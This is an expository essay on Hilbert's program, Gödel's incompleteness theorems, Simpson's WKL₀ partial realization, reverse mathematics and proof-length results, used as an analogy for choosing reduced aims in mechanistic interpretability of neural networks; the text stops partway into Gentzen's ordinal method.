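# What interpretability can aim for if complete understanding is out of reach: lessons from Hilbert's program

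## Hilbert's program, Gödel's theorems and the aim of explaining neural networks

In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed a plan, now called Hilbert's program, to justify all of mathematics, including its reasoning about infinite collections, by elementary arguments about whole numbers and strings of symbols. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems that ruled this out, but work on the program continued. Over the following decades logicians established how much of mathematics one can justify in Hilbert's way and what one must assume to justify more. Several of their answers are exact theorems.

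Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, is the part of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Some of its founders hoped to take whole networks apart and explain every piece, but this has proved difficult enough that researchers now argue about what to aim for instead. No known theorem rules out understanding a network, so the parallel with Gödel is inexact in an important way. Still, the logicians had to choose a reduced aim after the full one failed, and they left a detailed record of how they chose it.

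### Hilbert's three steps

Hilbert's program began as a reply to critics. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic. By 1920 the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer was arguing that mathematicians had no right to treat an infinite collection as a finished object, and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl sided with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert answered Weyl in three talks in Hamburg in the summer of 1921, where the program took its mature form.

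Hilbert agreed with his critics that the infinite was the weak point, and he thought that physics offered no example of it. But he believed that mathematicians could keep infinite objects as useful tools if someone showed, by means that even Brouwer would accept, that reasoning with them never leads to a wrong answer about finite things. *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (Simpson, 1988) divides the plan into three steps.

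One step in Hilbert's program was to isolate the finitistic part of mathematics. Finitistic reasoning is elementary reasoning about whole numbers and finite strings of symbols that never treats an infinite collection as a finished object. Hilbert's numbers were rows of strokes, and 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 meant that || followed by ||| gives the same row as ||| followed by ||. A finitist can also claim that, for a particular prime p, some prime lies between p + 1 and p! + 1, because a finite search settles it. Claims about all numbers need more care because, as Hilbert wrote in 1928, "one cannot, after all, try out all numbers." A finitist therefore reads "1 + n = n + 1" as a rule that gives a definite claim for any particular number n.

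Hilbert's plan was to formalize the rest of mathematics as one large system, with a fixed alphabet, a list of axioms, and rules of inference that a clerk could apply without understanding them. A proof in this system is a finite string of symbols, even when the theorem is about infinite sets. The plan depends on this because finite strings are the kind of object that finitistic reasoning can handle.

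Hilbert's program sought to prove by finitistic means that the large system is consistent, meaning that no string that obeys its rules is a proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

The logic of "not" and "if … then" alone has a simple consistency proof. An assignment makes each letter true or false, and a small table gives the values of longer formulas. Every axiom is true under every assignment, and the single rule of inference preserves this property. Every line of every proof is therefore true, and since a contradiction is false, no proof contains one. This argument uses only finite tables and finite strings. Hilbert wanted a proof of this kind for arithmetic, calculus and set theory.

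### Why consistency would have been enough

Weyl complained that Hilbert would "secure not truth, but the consistency of analysis". A consistent theory can be false, but for one class of sentences, consistency does guarantee truth.

Goldbach's conjecture, from a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite calculation can check any particular even number; for example, 100 = 3 + 97. This makes the conjecture a Π⁰₁ ("pi-zero-one") sentence, a statement that every whole number has some property that a computation can check. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proved a weaker statement, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). The new theorem, also a Π⁰₁ sentence, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd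 number of prime factors, counting repeats.

Suppose someone proves Goldbach's conjecture in Hilbert's large system, using infinite sets throughout. Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reconstructs an argument from a 1928 paper by Hilbert that a finitist, who does not accept infinite sets, should still believe the result if there is a finitistic proof that the system is consistent. Applied to Goldbach's conjecture, the argument runs as follows.

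1. Suppose that some even number N greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes.
2. A finite calculation confirms this: go through all the pairs that add up to N and find a non-prime in each.
3. The large system contains elementary arithmetic, so one can write the calculation out as a formal proof that N is not the sum of two primes.
4. The system also proves that every even number greater than 2 is such a sum. Put N into that theorem, and the system proves that N is the sum of two primes.
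5. The system now proves a sentence and its negation, which the consistency proof has excluded. So there is no such N.

The finitist does not have to believe in an infinite set at any step. Hilbert compared infinite objects to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians add to the real numbers to make the theory simpler. Adding them is safe as long as it creates no contradiction among the real numbers.

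The guarantee does not extend to Π⁰₂ sentences. A Π⁰₂ sentence states that every whole number has a partner, meaning another number that stands in a checkable relation to it. Euclid's theorem that for every number there is a larger prime is an example. If a Π⁰₂ sentence is false, some number has no partner, but a finite search may never reveal this, so a consistent system can prove a false Π⁰₂ sentence. A finitist also wants a Π⁰₂ theorem to come with a method for finding the partner. Euclid's proof supplies one, since it shows that testing the numbers from p + 1 to p! + 1 will find a prime larger than a given prime p.

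### An exact version of the program

Hilbert never precisely defined finitistic reasoning. Simpson does not count this as a defect, because a successful consistency proof would have been obviously finitistic and nobody would have needed a precise definition. But showing that no such proof exists does require one.

The usual choice is PRA, or primitive recursive arithmetic. In PRA one defines a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting its value at n + 1 from its value at n. Multiplication, for example, is defined by 0 × m = 0 and (n + 1) × m = (n × m) + m. PRA also allows proof by induction, but only for formulas without "for all" or "there is". The philosopher William Tait argued in 1981 that PRA contains exactly the reasoning that any serious thinking about numbers presupposes, and most logicians have agreed with him.

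The choice can be disputed in both directions. Charles Parsons held that even exponentiation goes beyond what Hilbert's appeal to intuition can support. Georg Kreisel's broader analysis admitted everything provable in first-order arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers with full induction. Zach also points out that Hilbert's circle was using methods stronger than PRA in supposedly finitistic proofs by 1923, and it is unclear whether they noticed. None of this saves the program, since Gödel's argument works against Kreisel's boundary as well as Tait's.

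Simpson uses Z₂, second-order arithmetic, as the large system. It deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A set of whole numbers can code a real number, and Z₂ is more than adequate for classical calculus. A stronger system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, would not change the argument.

Hilbert needed Z₂ to be conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences. A stronger system is conservative over a weaker one for a class of sentences if the weaker one can also prove every sentence of that class that the stronger one proves. If PRA proved the consistency of Z₂, the Goldbach argument could be carried out in PRA, and this conservativity would follow. Infinite sets might still make proofs shorter or easier to find, but any Π⁰₁ theorem proved with them would also have a finitist proof. Simpson counts conservativity as the definitive form of Hilbert's goal, which slightly simplifies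 the history. According to Zach, Hilbert never clearly named conservativity for general statements as an aim, and his collaborator Paul Bernays later pointed out that consistency proofs establish it.

### Gödel's two theorems

In 1928 Hilbert thought his program was almost finished. At a congress in Bologna that year, he announced that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory, and that only one elementary theorem remained to be proved for analysis. In September 1930, Gödel announced the first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg.

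The theorem is that every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, fails to prove some true sentence of arithmetic. Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" becomes an ordinary relation between numbers that a computation can check. He used this relation to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G. If the system proved G, some number would code that proof. The system could confirm this by calculation and would therefore also refute G, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, so G is true. G is a Π⁰₁ sentence, meaning that it attributes a checkable property to every number, in this case the property of not coding a proof of G. Hilbert's argument was supposed to cover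 sentences of this kind.

The second incompleteness theorem concerns the sentence Con(T), which states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in the system T. If T is consistent and meets the same conditions, T does not prove Con(T). The argument of the previous paragraph is elementary enough to be formalized in T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it does not. Von Neumann, who had been in the audience at Königsberg, worked this out soon afterwards and wrote to Gödel, who already had the result.

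Here is how the second theorem blocks the consistency proof that Hilbert wanted.

1. Suppose that someone has a finitistic proof that Z₂ is consistent.
2. PRA captures finitistic reasoning, so one can rewrite the proof as a derivation of Con(Z₂) in PRA.
3. Everything that PRA proves, Z₂ proves too. So Z₂ proves Con(Z₂).
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, Z₂ is then inconsistent. If Z₂ is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the supposed proof does not exist.

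PRA cannot prove even its own consistency, let alone that of a far stronger system. Simpson also gives a specific counterexample to conservativity. The consistency of first-order arithmetic is a Π⁰₁ sentence that Z₂ proves and PRA does not.

The weakest step in the argument may be the claim that a formal system captures all finitistic reasoning. Gödel's 1931 paper left open the possibility that some finitistic methods cannot be formalized, and Bernays wrote to him in January of that year that he also considered the question unsettled. No proposed example of such a method convinced people. Zach reports that since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted that the methods Hilbert's school had counted as finitistic can all be formalized in first-order arithmetic.

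The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has tried another way out by questioning whether Con(T) is the only fair way to express consistency. For instance, one can count a derivation as a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code number refutes the same formula. First-order arithmetic proves that it is consistent in this altered sense. But the altered definition already guarantees much of what the consistency proof was supposed to establish, and Zach doubts that Hilbert would have accepted it.

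Gödel's theorems rule out reducing all of infinite mathematics to PRA, but Simpson stresses that they do not show anything wrong with formalizing infinite mathematics or with PRA as an account of finitistic reasoning. Mathematicians could still ask how much of infinite mathematics does reduce, and Simpson answers, using a system called WKL₀, that a large part does. They could also enlarge the trusted base, meaning the methods that one accepts without further justification and to which one reduces everything else.

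### Neural networks and the aim of taking them apart

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed when the finished network runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular input, such as a picture or a sentence, so they change with the input. A neuron is a unit in the chain that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on.

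Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can recompute every step, but the steps come without an explanation. Developers design the training process and have to discover afterwards how the trained network solves a problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which in effect turns numbers into rotations and combines the angles, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

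Interpretability researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network's activity represents, such as the presence of a dog's head in a picture. Early researchers hoped to find one feature per neuron, but single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. One tool for separating these features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few components that people may be able to interpret.

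A circuit is a small set of a network's parts and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing the output of some part with a fixed or altered value and seeing what changes. If the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, that is some evidence of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. This evidence is not conclusive, because an explanation can predict the right outputs on the test inputs and still describe the wrong mechanism. An explanation's unexplained remainder is whatever part of the computation it leaves out.

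Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering, whether of an engine or a neural network, as a cycle. One divides the object into parts, hypothesizes what each part does, and tests the hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, one revises it or divides the object differently.

The hope of doing this for a whole network goes back to the field's first years. In 2020 Chris Olah, one of its founders, wrote with colleagues that for small enough circuits, claims about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. It seemed to them that, with enough work, one could reduce claims about a whole model to claims about its circuits, which might then serve as an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, repeated the passage and explicitly compared circuits to the axioms of mathematics. Mathematicians do not do all their work from the axioms, but they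 can fall back on them to check a claim, and Olah wanted circuits to play the same role.

Olah started from the smallest pieces because researchers who start from a plausible guess tend to find support for it whether or not it is right. Suppose a researcher guesses that a layer of an image network detects dog heads. The layer may instead contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A test for a dog-head detector will then succeed, even though the network does not build one until the next layer.

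The essay's largest ambition was for safety: Olah wanted to be able to establish claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually measures average performance over some range of inputs, but a claim like this covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any that the developers tried. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate, and so a way to reason about all of a model's behaviour. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working, and presented it as a "north star" for research at the time. Olah also hoped that people could do the analysis without handing it to other AI systems, partly because they would then have to decide whether to trust those systems.

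In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues defined understanding a network more loosely, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Because either ability is enough, the definition covers both predicting a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs, which is close to Olah's full aim, and fixing one fault with partial knowledge of one component.

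After 1931, a logician who proposed a smaller aim than Hilbert's could state exactly which part of mathematics was to be reduced to which trusted methods, and for which class of sentences. Interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on terms for stating their aims this precisely. If they cannot explain a network completely, which smaller aims are worth pursuing, and how would they recognize them?

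## A large part of mathematics justified by finite reasoning: Simpson's partial realization

The logician Stephen Simpson kept Hilbert's standard of justification but applied it to only part of mathematics. Z₂, the system that stands for infinite mathematics as a whole, is not conservative over PRA. But it has many subsystems, formed by leaving out some of the axioms about which sets exist. Simpson asked how much of infinite mathematics can be developed in subsystems that are conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences. Logicians can ask whether a given theorem is provable in such a subsystem, and they can often prove the answer. Simpson called justifying a large part of mathematics by this finitistic standard a partial realization of Hilbert's program.

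### An axiom about infinite trees

Most of this work uses WKL₀, a subsystem of Z₂ that Harvey Friedman introduced in the 1970s. It consists of a weaker system, RCA₀, and one further axiom.

RCA₀ is roughly the mathematics of what a computer can calculate. The only sets of whole numbers it guarantees to exist are those whose membership some program can decide. It uses ordinary logic and, unlike PRA, allows induction for formulas that begin with a single "there is".

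The further axiom, weak König's lemma, is about trees made of finite sequences of 0s and 1s. A set of such sequences is a tree if, along with any sequence, it contains all the shorter sequences with which that one begins. Weak König's lemma is that every tree with infinitely many sequences has an infinite path, meaning an endless sequence of 0s and 1s whose beginnings all belong to the tree. Here is the start of one tree:

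```
start
├─ 0
│  ├─ 00
│  │  └─ 001    stops
│  └─ 01        stops
└─ 1
   ├─ 10
   │  ├─ 100    stops
   │  └─ 101
   │     └─ 1010 ...
   └─ 11        stops
```

Suppose this tree goes on forever beyond 1010. Only finitely many of its sequences begin with 0, so an infinite path has to begin with 1. Only one begins with 11, so the second digit has to be 0, and so on. Likewise, in any infinite tree, if infinitely many sequences continue from some point, infinitely many continue from at least one of the two next points, so the path can go there.

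It is hard to know which of the two to choose. A finite search can show that a branch has stopped, but it may never show that a branch will go on forever. For some trees, no program can find a path, even though a program can decide which sequences are in the tree. We can build such a tree by numbering all computer programs and excluding a sequence of length L if, for some n up to L, program n outputs the sequence's nth digit when it runs on input n for at most L steps. The tree still has sequences of every length, because we can always choose an nth digit that differs from program n's output on input n. But if program n computed an infinite path, its output on input n would be the path's nth digit, so every long enough beginning of that path would be excluded from the tree. Weak König's lemma therefore asserts that certain infinite objects exist even when there is no method for finding them,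 which is the kind of reasoning Brouwer objected to.

Much of ordinary analysis depends on the lemma, including the Heine–Borel theorem. Suppose an endless list of open intervals covers the line segment from 0 to 1, meaning that every point of the segment lies inside at least one interval. By the theorem, finitely many of the intervals already cover the segment. To prove this, we cut the segment in half, cut the halves in half, and so on. We name each piece with a sequence of 0s and 1s, where 0 means "left" and 1 means "right", so 01 is the right half of the left half. A sequence of length n goes in the tree if the first n intervals on the list fail to cover its piece.

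If no finite number of intervals covered the segment, this tree would be infinite, and by weak König's lemma it would have an infinite path. The pieces along the path shrink to a single point. Some interval on the list contains that point and therefore every small enough piece around it. But then those pieces do not belong in the tree, which is a contradiction.

### Friedman's theorem and Sieg's transformation

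Friedman proved that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, so any Π⁰₂ sentence that WKL₀ proves with the help of infinite paths can also be proved in PRA. Hilbert's own argument from consistency covered only Π⁰₁ sentences, so for this part of mathematics Friedman's theorem gives more than Hilbert asked for. A Π⁰₂ sentence states that for every number x there is a number y that stands in a given relation to x. The PRA proof supplies a primitive recursive function that computes such a y from x, even if the original proof used paths that no program can find.

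This result also follows in two steps. Leo Harrington showed that WKL₀ proves nothing about whole numbers that RCA₀ alone cannot prove. Charles Parsons had already shown that PRA proves every Π⁰₂ sentence that follows from RCA₀'s form of induction.

Friedman's original proof used models, which are infinite structures that satisfy the axioms, and this is a problem if the aim is to persuade a finitist. The philosopher John Burgess (1999), in *Review of Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, compared offering a finitist such a proof to telling an atheist to accept a doctrine because the pope has proclaimed it and has also proclaimed himself infallible. Burgess held that the theorem partially realizes Hilbert's program only once it has a finitist proof.

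Wilfried Sieg supplied one in 1985. He described a primitive recursive procedure that turns any WKL₀ proof of a Π⁰₂ sentence into a PRA proof of the same sentence. PRA proves that the procedure always works, so a finitist never has to trust infinite reasoning.

Eastaugh (2018), in *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis*, explains that if WKL₀ proved 0 = 1, Sieg's procedure would turn that proof into a proof of 0 = 1 in PRA. This argument can be carried out in PRA, so PRA proves "if PRA is consistent, then WKL₀ is consistent". This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because PRA still does not prove that either system is consistent. Simpson (1999) argued in *Hilbert's program and RCF*, part of an online exchange with Friedman, that Hilbert's program had always included consistency relative to PRA as well as consistency proved within it.

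The reduction adds a reason to believe the conclusion of an infinitary proof if that conclusion is a statement about finite things. Simpson concedes that the reduction does not make anyone more certain that the proof contains no mistakes.

### What WKL₀ proves

All this would matter little if WKL₀ could prove only elementary facts. According to Simpson, its theorems include:

- the Heine–Borel theorem, also for closed bounded regions in any number of dimensions;
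- the basic facts about continuous functions, for example that a continuous function on a closed rectangle has a maximum and an integral;
- the existence of solutions to systems of ordinary differential equations, at least near the starting point;
- the Hahn–Banach theorem, a central tool of functional analysis, for separable spaces (those that a countable set of points can approximate);
- several existence theorems of algebra, such as that every countable field has an algebraic closure, a larger field in which all its polynomial equations have solutions.

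Simpson applied the second item to number theory. Number theorists often prove facts about whole numbers by contour integration, which means integrating a function along a curve in the complex plane. They have also looked for "elementary" proofs of these facts, meaning proofs that avoid complex analysis. Simpson pointed out that one can formalize contour integration in WKL₀. By Friedman's theorem, any Π⁰₂ theorem about numbers proved by contour integration therefore also has a proof in PRA. Sieg's procedure will produce that proof without any new idea about the numbers.

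The result covers only Π⁰₂ sentences, and the prime number theorem in its usual form is not one. The theorem gives an approximate count of the primes below n. Its usual form states that for every margin of error there is a point beyond which every count is within that margin, so a second "every" follows the "there is". The result does cover a sharper version of the theorem that gives an explicit formula for the point.

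### Finding the axioms that a theorem needs

The theorem on differential equations first seemed to need more than WKL₀. The equation y′ = f(x, y) prescribes a slope at each point of the plane near the origin. A solution is a curve through the origin that has the prescribed slope at every point along it. If f is continuous, the theorem guarantees at least one solution on some interval around x = 0. There may be more than one. For example, y = 0 and y = x³ both solve y′ = 3y^(2/3).

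The textbook proof builds approximate solutions from ever shorter straight segments. These approximations may not converge to one curve, so the proof uses the Ascoli lemma to select a subsequence that does. The lemma is provable in a stronger subsystem, ACA₀, which guarantees a set for every condition stated using only "for all numbers" and "there is a number". But ACA₀ contains all of first-order arithmetic and therefore proves that PRA is consistent. PRA does not prove this Π⁰₁ sentence, so ACA₀ is not conservative over PRA. If proving that differential equations have solutions required ACA₀, a finitist could not justify the theorem.

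Reverse mathematics, which Friedman began and Simpson developed, can settle such questions. Mathematicians normally derive theorems from axioms, but in reverse mathematics they add the theorem to RCA₀ and try to derive the axioms from it. If this works, no system that contains RCA₀ can prove the theorem without also proving those axioms.

The derivation of weak König's lemma from the Heine–Borel theorem shows how this can be done. Take a tree with no infinite path. Let sequences of 0s and 1s name pieces of the segment from 0 to 1 as before, but keep the left and right thirds of each piece instead of its halves, so that gaps separate the pieces. Now collect all the gaps, which are open intervals. For each sequence that is not in the tree but would be if its last digit were removed, add an open interval slightly larger than its piece.

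These intervals cover the whole segment. A point outside the gaps corresponds to an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and since the tree has no infinite path, that sequence eventually leaves the tree. By Heine–Borel, finitely many of the intervals cover the segment. So there is a length by which every sequence has left the tree, and the tree is finite. An infinite tree must therefore have an infinite path.

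Simpson recounts how this method worked for differential equations. The axioms of ACA₀ follow from the Ascoli lemma, so the Ascoli lemma needs them. The attempt to derive them from the existence theorem failed, which suggested that the theorem might have a proof from weaker axioms. Simpson's *Which set existence axioms are needed to prove the Cauchy/Peano theorem* gave a proof in WKL₀, which is much harder than the textbook proof. Simpson then derived weak König's lemma from the existence theorem, so the theorem needs weak König's lemma and nothing stronger.

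The method also shows which theorems are not finitistically reducible. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, is equivalent to the axioms of ACA₀. Adding it to RCA₀ therefore gives a proof that PRA is consistent, so no new proof of the theorem can make it finitistically reducible. Eastaugh notes that a finitist can accept this classification, because RCA₀, the system in which logicians carry it out, is itself reducible to PRA.

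### How much of mathematics is covered?

Simpson estimated that one can formalize "at least 85% of existing mathematics" in WKL₀ or in other systems that are conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences. This was an expert's guess rather than a count from a sample of papers or theorems, and he did not specify whether the percentage refers to theorems, pages or branches of the subject. The estimate allows for stronger conservative systems than the ones he describes and excludes highly set-theoretical topics. In the 1999 exchange, Simpson wrote only of "a remarkably large portion of mathematics". The individual theorems are much better supported than the percentage because each comes with a proof.

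Simpson and his student Douglas Brown defined a system, WKL₀⁺, that is stronger than WKL₀ and still meets Hilbert's standard. It adds a version of the Baire category theorem, another standard tool for proving that points with given properties exist. WKL₀⁺ proves further theorems of functional analysis, such as the open mapping theorem for separable spaces, and it is also conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences.

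Eastaugh concludes from this that the natural divisions within mathematics need not coincide with the limits of what a given standard can justify. Many familiar theorems are equivalent to weak König's lemma, so WKL₀ is a natural place for a mathematician to stop. The same is not true of Brown and Simpson's extra axiom, yet the finitist has just as good a reason to accept its consequences.

The largest later gain concerns a theorem of Frank Ramsey's. Ramsey's theorem for pairs is that if any two people in an infinite population either know each other or don't, there is always an infinite group whose members all know each other or an infinite group whose members are all strangers. A similar theorem holds when groups of three, instead of pairs, are sorted into two kinds. The version for triples is equivalent to the axioms of ACA₀, so it is not finitistically reducible.

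The version for pairs was harder to classify. David Seetapun and Theodore Slaman showed in the 1990s that it is weaker than ACA₀, but it remained open which Π⁰₂ sentences it implies. Patey and Yokoyama (2016), in *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors*, proved that adding it to WKL₀ gives a system still conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences. Neither Ramsey's theorem for pairs nor weak König's lemma implies the other over RCA₀, so the result extended what a finitist can use.

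The result has some bearing on computer science, because some tools for checking that a program always halts rely on Ramsey's theorem for pairs. "This program halts on every input" is a Π⁰₂ sentence because it has the form "for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped." So any proof of it in WKL₀ with Ramsey's theorem for pairs guarantees that a primitive recursive function bounds the program's running time.

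Logicians do not yet have a full description of what the theorem implies about whole numbers, as Le Houérou, Patey and Yokoyama note in *Conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and well-foundedness* (2024). Their *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs* (2024) covers a wider class of sentences, but its base system also includes a principle that amounts to "a finite union of finite sets is finite". The principle is unavoidable, since Ramsey's theorem for pairs implies it.

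### Objections

Simpson answered several objections in the 1988 paper, including that the work is piecemeal. Hilbert wanted to justify infinite mathematics once and for all, whereas Simpson and his colleagues had to reprove theorems one by one in special systems. Simpson replied that many branches of mathematics rest on a few key existence theorems, and that once these are proved in WKL₀, the rest of the branch follows routinely. But he admitted that his "plodding procedure" lacked the sweep of Hilbert's plan. He wanted to reduce some large and easily recognized part of mathematics all at once, but did not know whether this was possible.

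A related complaint is that proofs in WKL₀ can be much more complicated than the usual ones, as they are for differential equations. Simpson compared this to the nineteenth-century reform of calculus, when Karl Weierstrass replaced arguments about infinitely small quantities with longer arguments about finite ones. Hilbert had explicitly taken that reform as a model.

Another objection is that Z₂ has to code real numbers, continuous functions and spaces as sets of whole numbers, in a somewhat arbitrary way, so a theorem about the codes may no longer belong to ordinary mathematics. Simpson answered that coding in set theory is just as arbitrary, and that one could add special variables for real numbers and other objects without proving anything new about whole numbers.

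Eastaugh shows that this does not always solve the problem. Someone has to prove that the codes faithfully represent the original objects, and for some uncountable spaces in topology that proof may need far stronger axioms than the theorem about the codes. A person who rejects those axioms can then deny that the coded sentence is a theorem of topology. Eastaugh suggests that the proof of faithfulness should use only methods that the person already accepts, or a conservative extension of them. The objection seems less serious for Simpson's main examples than for general topology, because real numbers and continuous functions have simple codes. It also does not affect the conservation theorem, because the Π⁰₂ sentences that theorem covers are about whole numbers and need no such codes.

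There is a dispute over whether PRA captures finitism. One proposal is to also admit the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function. Simpson argued that small additions like this would hardly change which theorems are reducible. Eastaugh thinks that Tait's case for PRA is strong but not conclusive, and that Simpson's position should therefore be taken seriously but not treated as established.

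Eastaugh discusses a subtler objection from Burgess's *On the outside looking in*. Even if PRA contains exactly the finitist's methods, the argument that it does is not finitistic. A finitist may accept each axiom of PRA on examining it and still be unable to conclude that everything PRA proves is acceptable. Sieg's procedure would then only give the finitist a PRA proof to check, axiom by axiom.

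Burgess also proposed weakening the induction in WKL₀ so that it applies only to properties that a bounded search can check, and adding an axiom that 2ⁿ exists for every n. The resulting system is conservative over a much weaker fragment of PRA, and a finitist can survey the whole of that fragment and approve it in advance. So anyone who finds PRA too strong can still have a partial realization that includes many, though not all, of the theorems on Simpson's list.

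### How long the finitist proofs are

Conservativity guarantees that a proof in PRA exists, but the proof may be too long for anyone to write down. In *On mathematical instrumentalism*, Caldon and Ignjatović (2005) compared PRA with IΣ₁, which has the same induction as RCA₀ but no sets. They found that IΣ₁ has a super-exponential speed-up over PRA, which means that for some theorems with short proofs in IΣ₁, even the shortest proof in PRA is enormously longer.

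Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020), in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, describe the growth in this case as a tower of exponents. Such a tower begins with 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next number, 2 to the power 65,536, has 19,729 digits. These are worst cases, and a particular theorem may have a short proof in both systems.

This enormous growth can come from removing induction for "there is" formulas, the step from RCA₀ down to PRA. Removing weak König's lemma, the principle about infinite trees, lengthens proofs only moderately. Jeremy Avigad proved in the 1990s that WKL₀ has only a polynomial speed-up over RCA₀, which means that proof lengths grow by no more than some fixed power. Caldon and Ignjatović also showed that systems of reverse mathematics with powerful mathematical principles have only a polynomial speed-up over IΣ₁.

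*A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* (2025) observes that conservation results usually involve either a polynomial increase in proof length or an increase beyond every elementary bound, meaning any bound written with a fixed number of stacked exponentials. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues showed that the increase is polynomial when Ramsey's theorem for pairs is added to WKL₀. They gave a fast algorithm that turns proofs of Π⁰₂ sentences, among others, into proofs in RCA₀. Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂*, later found a polynomial translation for the wider class of ∀Σ⁰₃ sentences, over the base system with the extra principle about finite unions.

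With weaker induction, in the kind of system that Burgess recommended to the cautious finitist, Ramsey's theorem for pairs is still conservative for Π⁰₂ sentences, but removing it can lengthen proofs by a tower of exponents. Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026) traced this growth in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size* by splitting the theorem into two steps. The first step finds an infinite group in which each person is acquainted with either all but finitely many of the others or only finitely many of them. The second finds, within such a group, an infinite set of people who are all acquainted or all unacquainted. Removing the first step can lengthen proofs by a tower of exponents, while removing the second lengthens them at most polynomially.

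This growth doesn't matter to someone who already trusts everything that PRA proves, because Sieg's theorem guarantees that the long proof exists. But if Burgess is right that a finitist must check each PRA proof, a proof too long for anyone to read is no help. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues remark that a large speed-up would suggest that a conservation result has "rather limited relevance in practice". They had Ramsey's theorem in mind, but the remark applies equally to the step from RCA₀ to PRA. Still, large speed-ups are a good reason to keep using infinite methods, since without those methods some finitist theorems would have no proof short enough to find.

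## Stronger assumptions and different questions: Gentzen, Feferman and Kreisel

Simpson kept Hilbert's finitistic standard and gave up part of mathematics. He had to give up first-order arithmetic, for example, because it proves that PRA is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, who worked in the tradition of Hilbert's school, instead kept all of first-order arithmetic and proved it consistent by adding one assumption to finitistic reasoning.

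### Removing the infinite from a proof

Gentzen's method has the same aim as an earlier method of Hilbert's, which is easier to follow. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, works through the simplest case of Hilbert's method. Hilbert replaced "there is a number with property A" with a name, e, for such a number. Suppose that a computation can check property A. The rule for e is that if any particular number t has property A, then e has it too.

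Suppose a proof of a simple equation uses this rule a few times and otherwise contains only calculation. To remove e, we first replace it with 0 throughout. Each use of the rule then becomes "if t has property A, then 0 has it", which we can check by calculation. If every use is true, nothing infinite remains in the proof. If one is false, then t has property A and 0 does not, so we check 1, 2, 3 and so on up to t and replace e with the first number that has the property. Every use of the rule is then true.

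A typical proof contains many such names, and the property that defines one name may mention others. Correcting one value can make another wrong, so the procedure has to redo earlier work. In the 1920s Wilhelm Ackermann believed he had a procedure for all of first-order arithmetic, and this was part of what Hilbert announced at Bologna. Zach recounts that von Neumann found a counterexample to it soon after Gödel's theorems appeared. A consistency proof of this kind needs both a procedure and a proof that it always stops.

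### Ordinals as weights

One way to prove that a procedure stops is to give each stage a weight that falls at every step. If the weights are whole numbers, the procedure must stop, because a weight that starts at n can fall at most n times. But simplifying a proof can increase the number of names or lines in it, so neither count will work as a weight.

Pairs of whole numbers can be ordered by their first entries, with the second entries used only to break ties. Then (2, 1) is above (1, 1,000,000), so a step down can lower the first entry by one and raise the second by any amount. A falling sequence of pairs still ends, because the first entry can fall only finitely often, and between those falls the second entry can fall only finitely often. The same reasoning extends to triples, quadruples, and so on.

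Mathematicians measure the length of such orderings with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. The whole numbers in their usual order have length ω, pairs have length ω², and triples have length ω³. Finite sequences of every length, suitably ordered, have length ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ ("epsilon-nought") is the smallest ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

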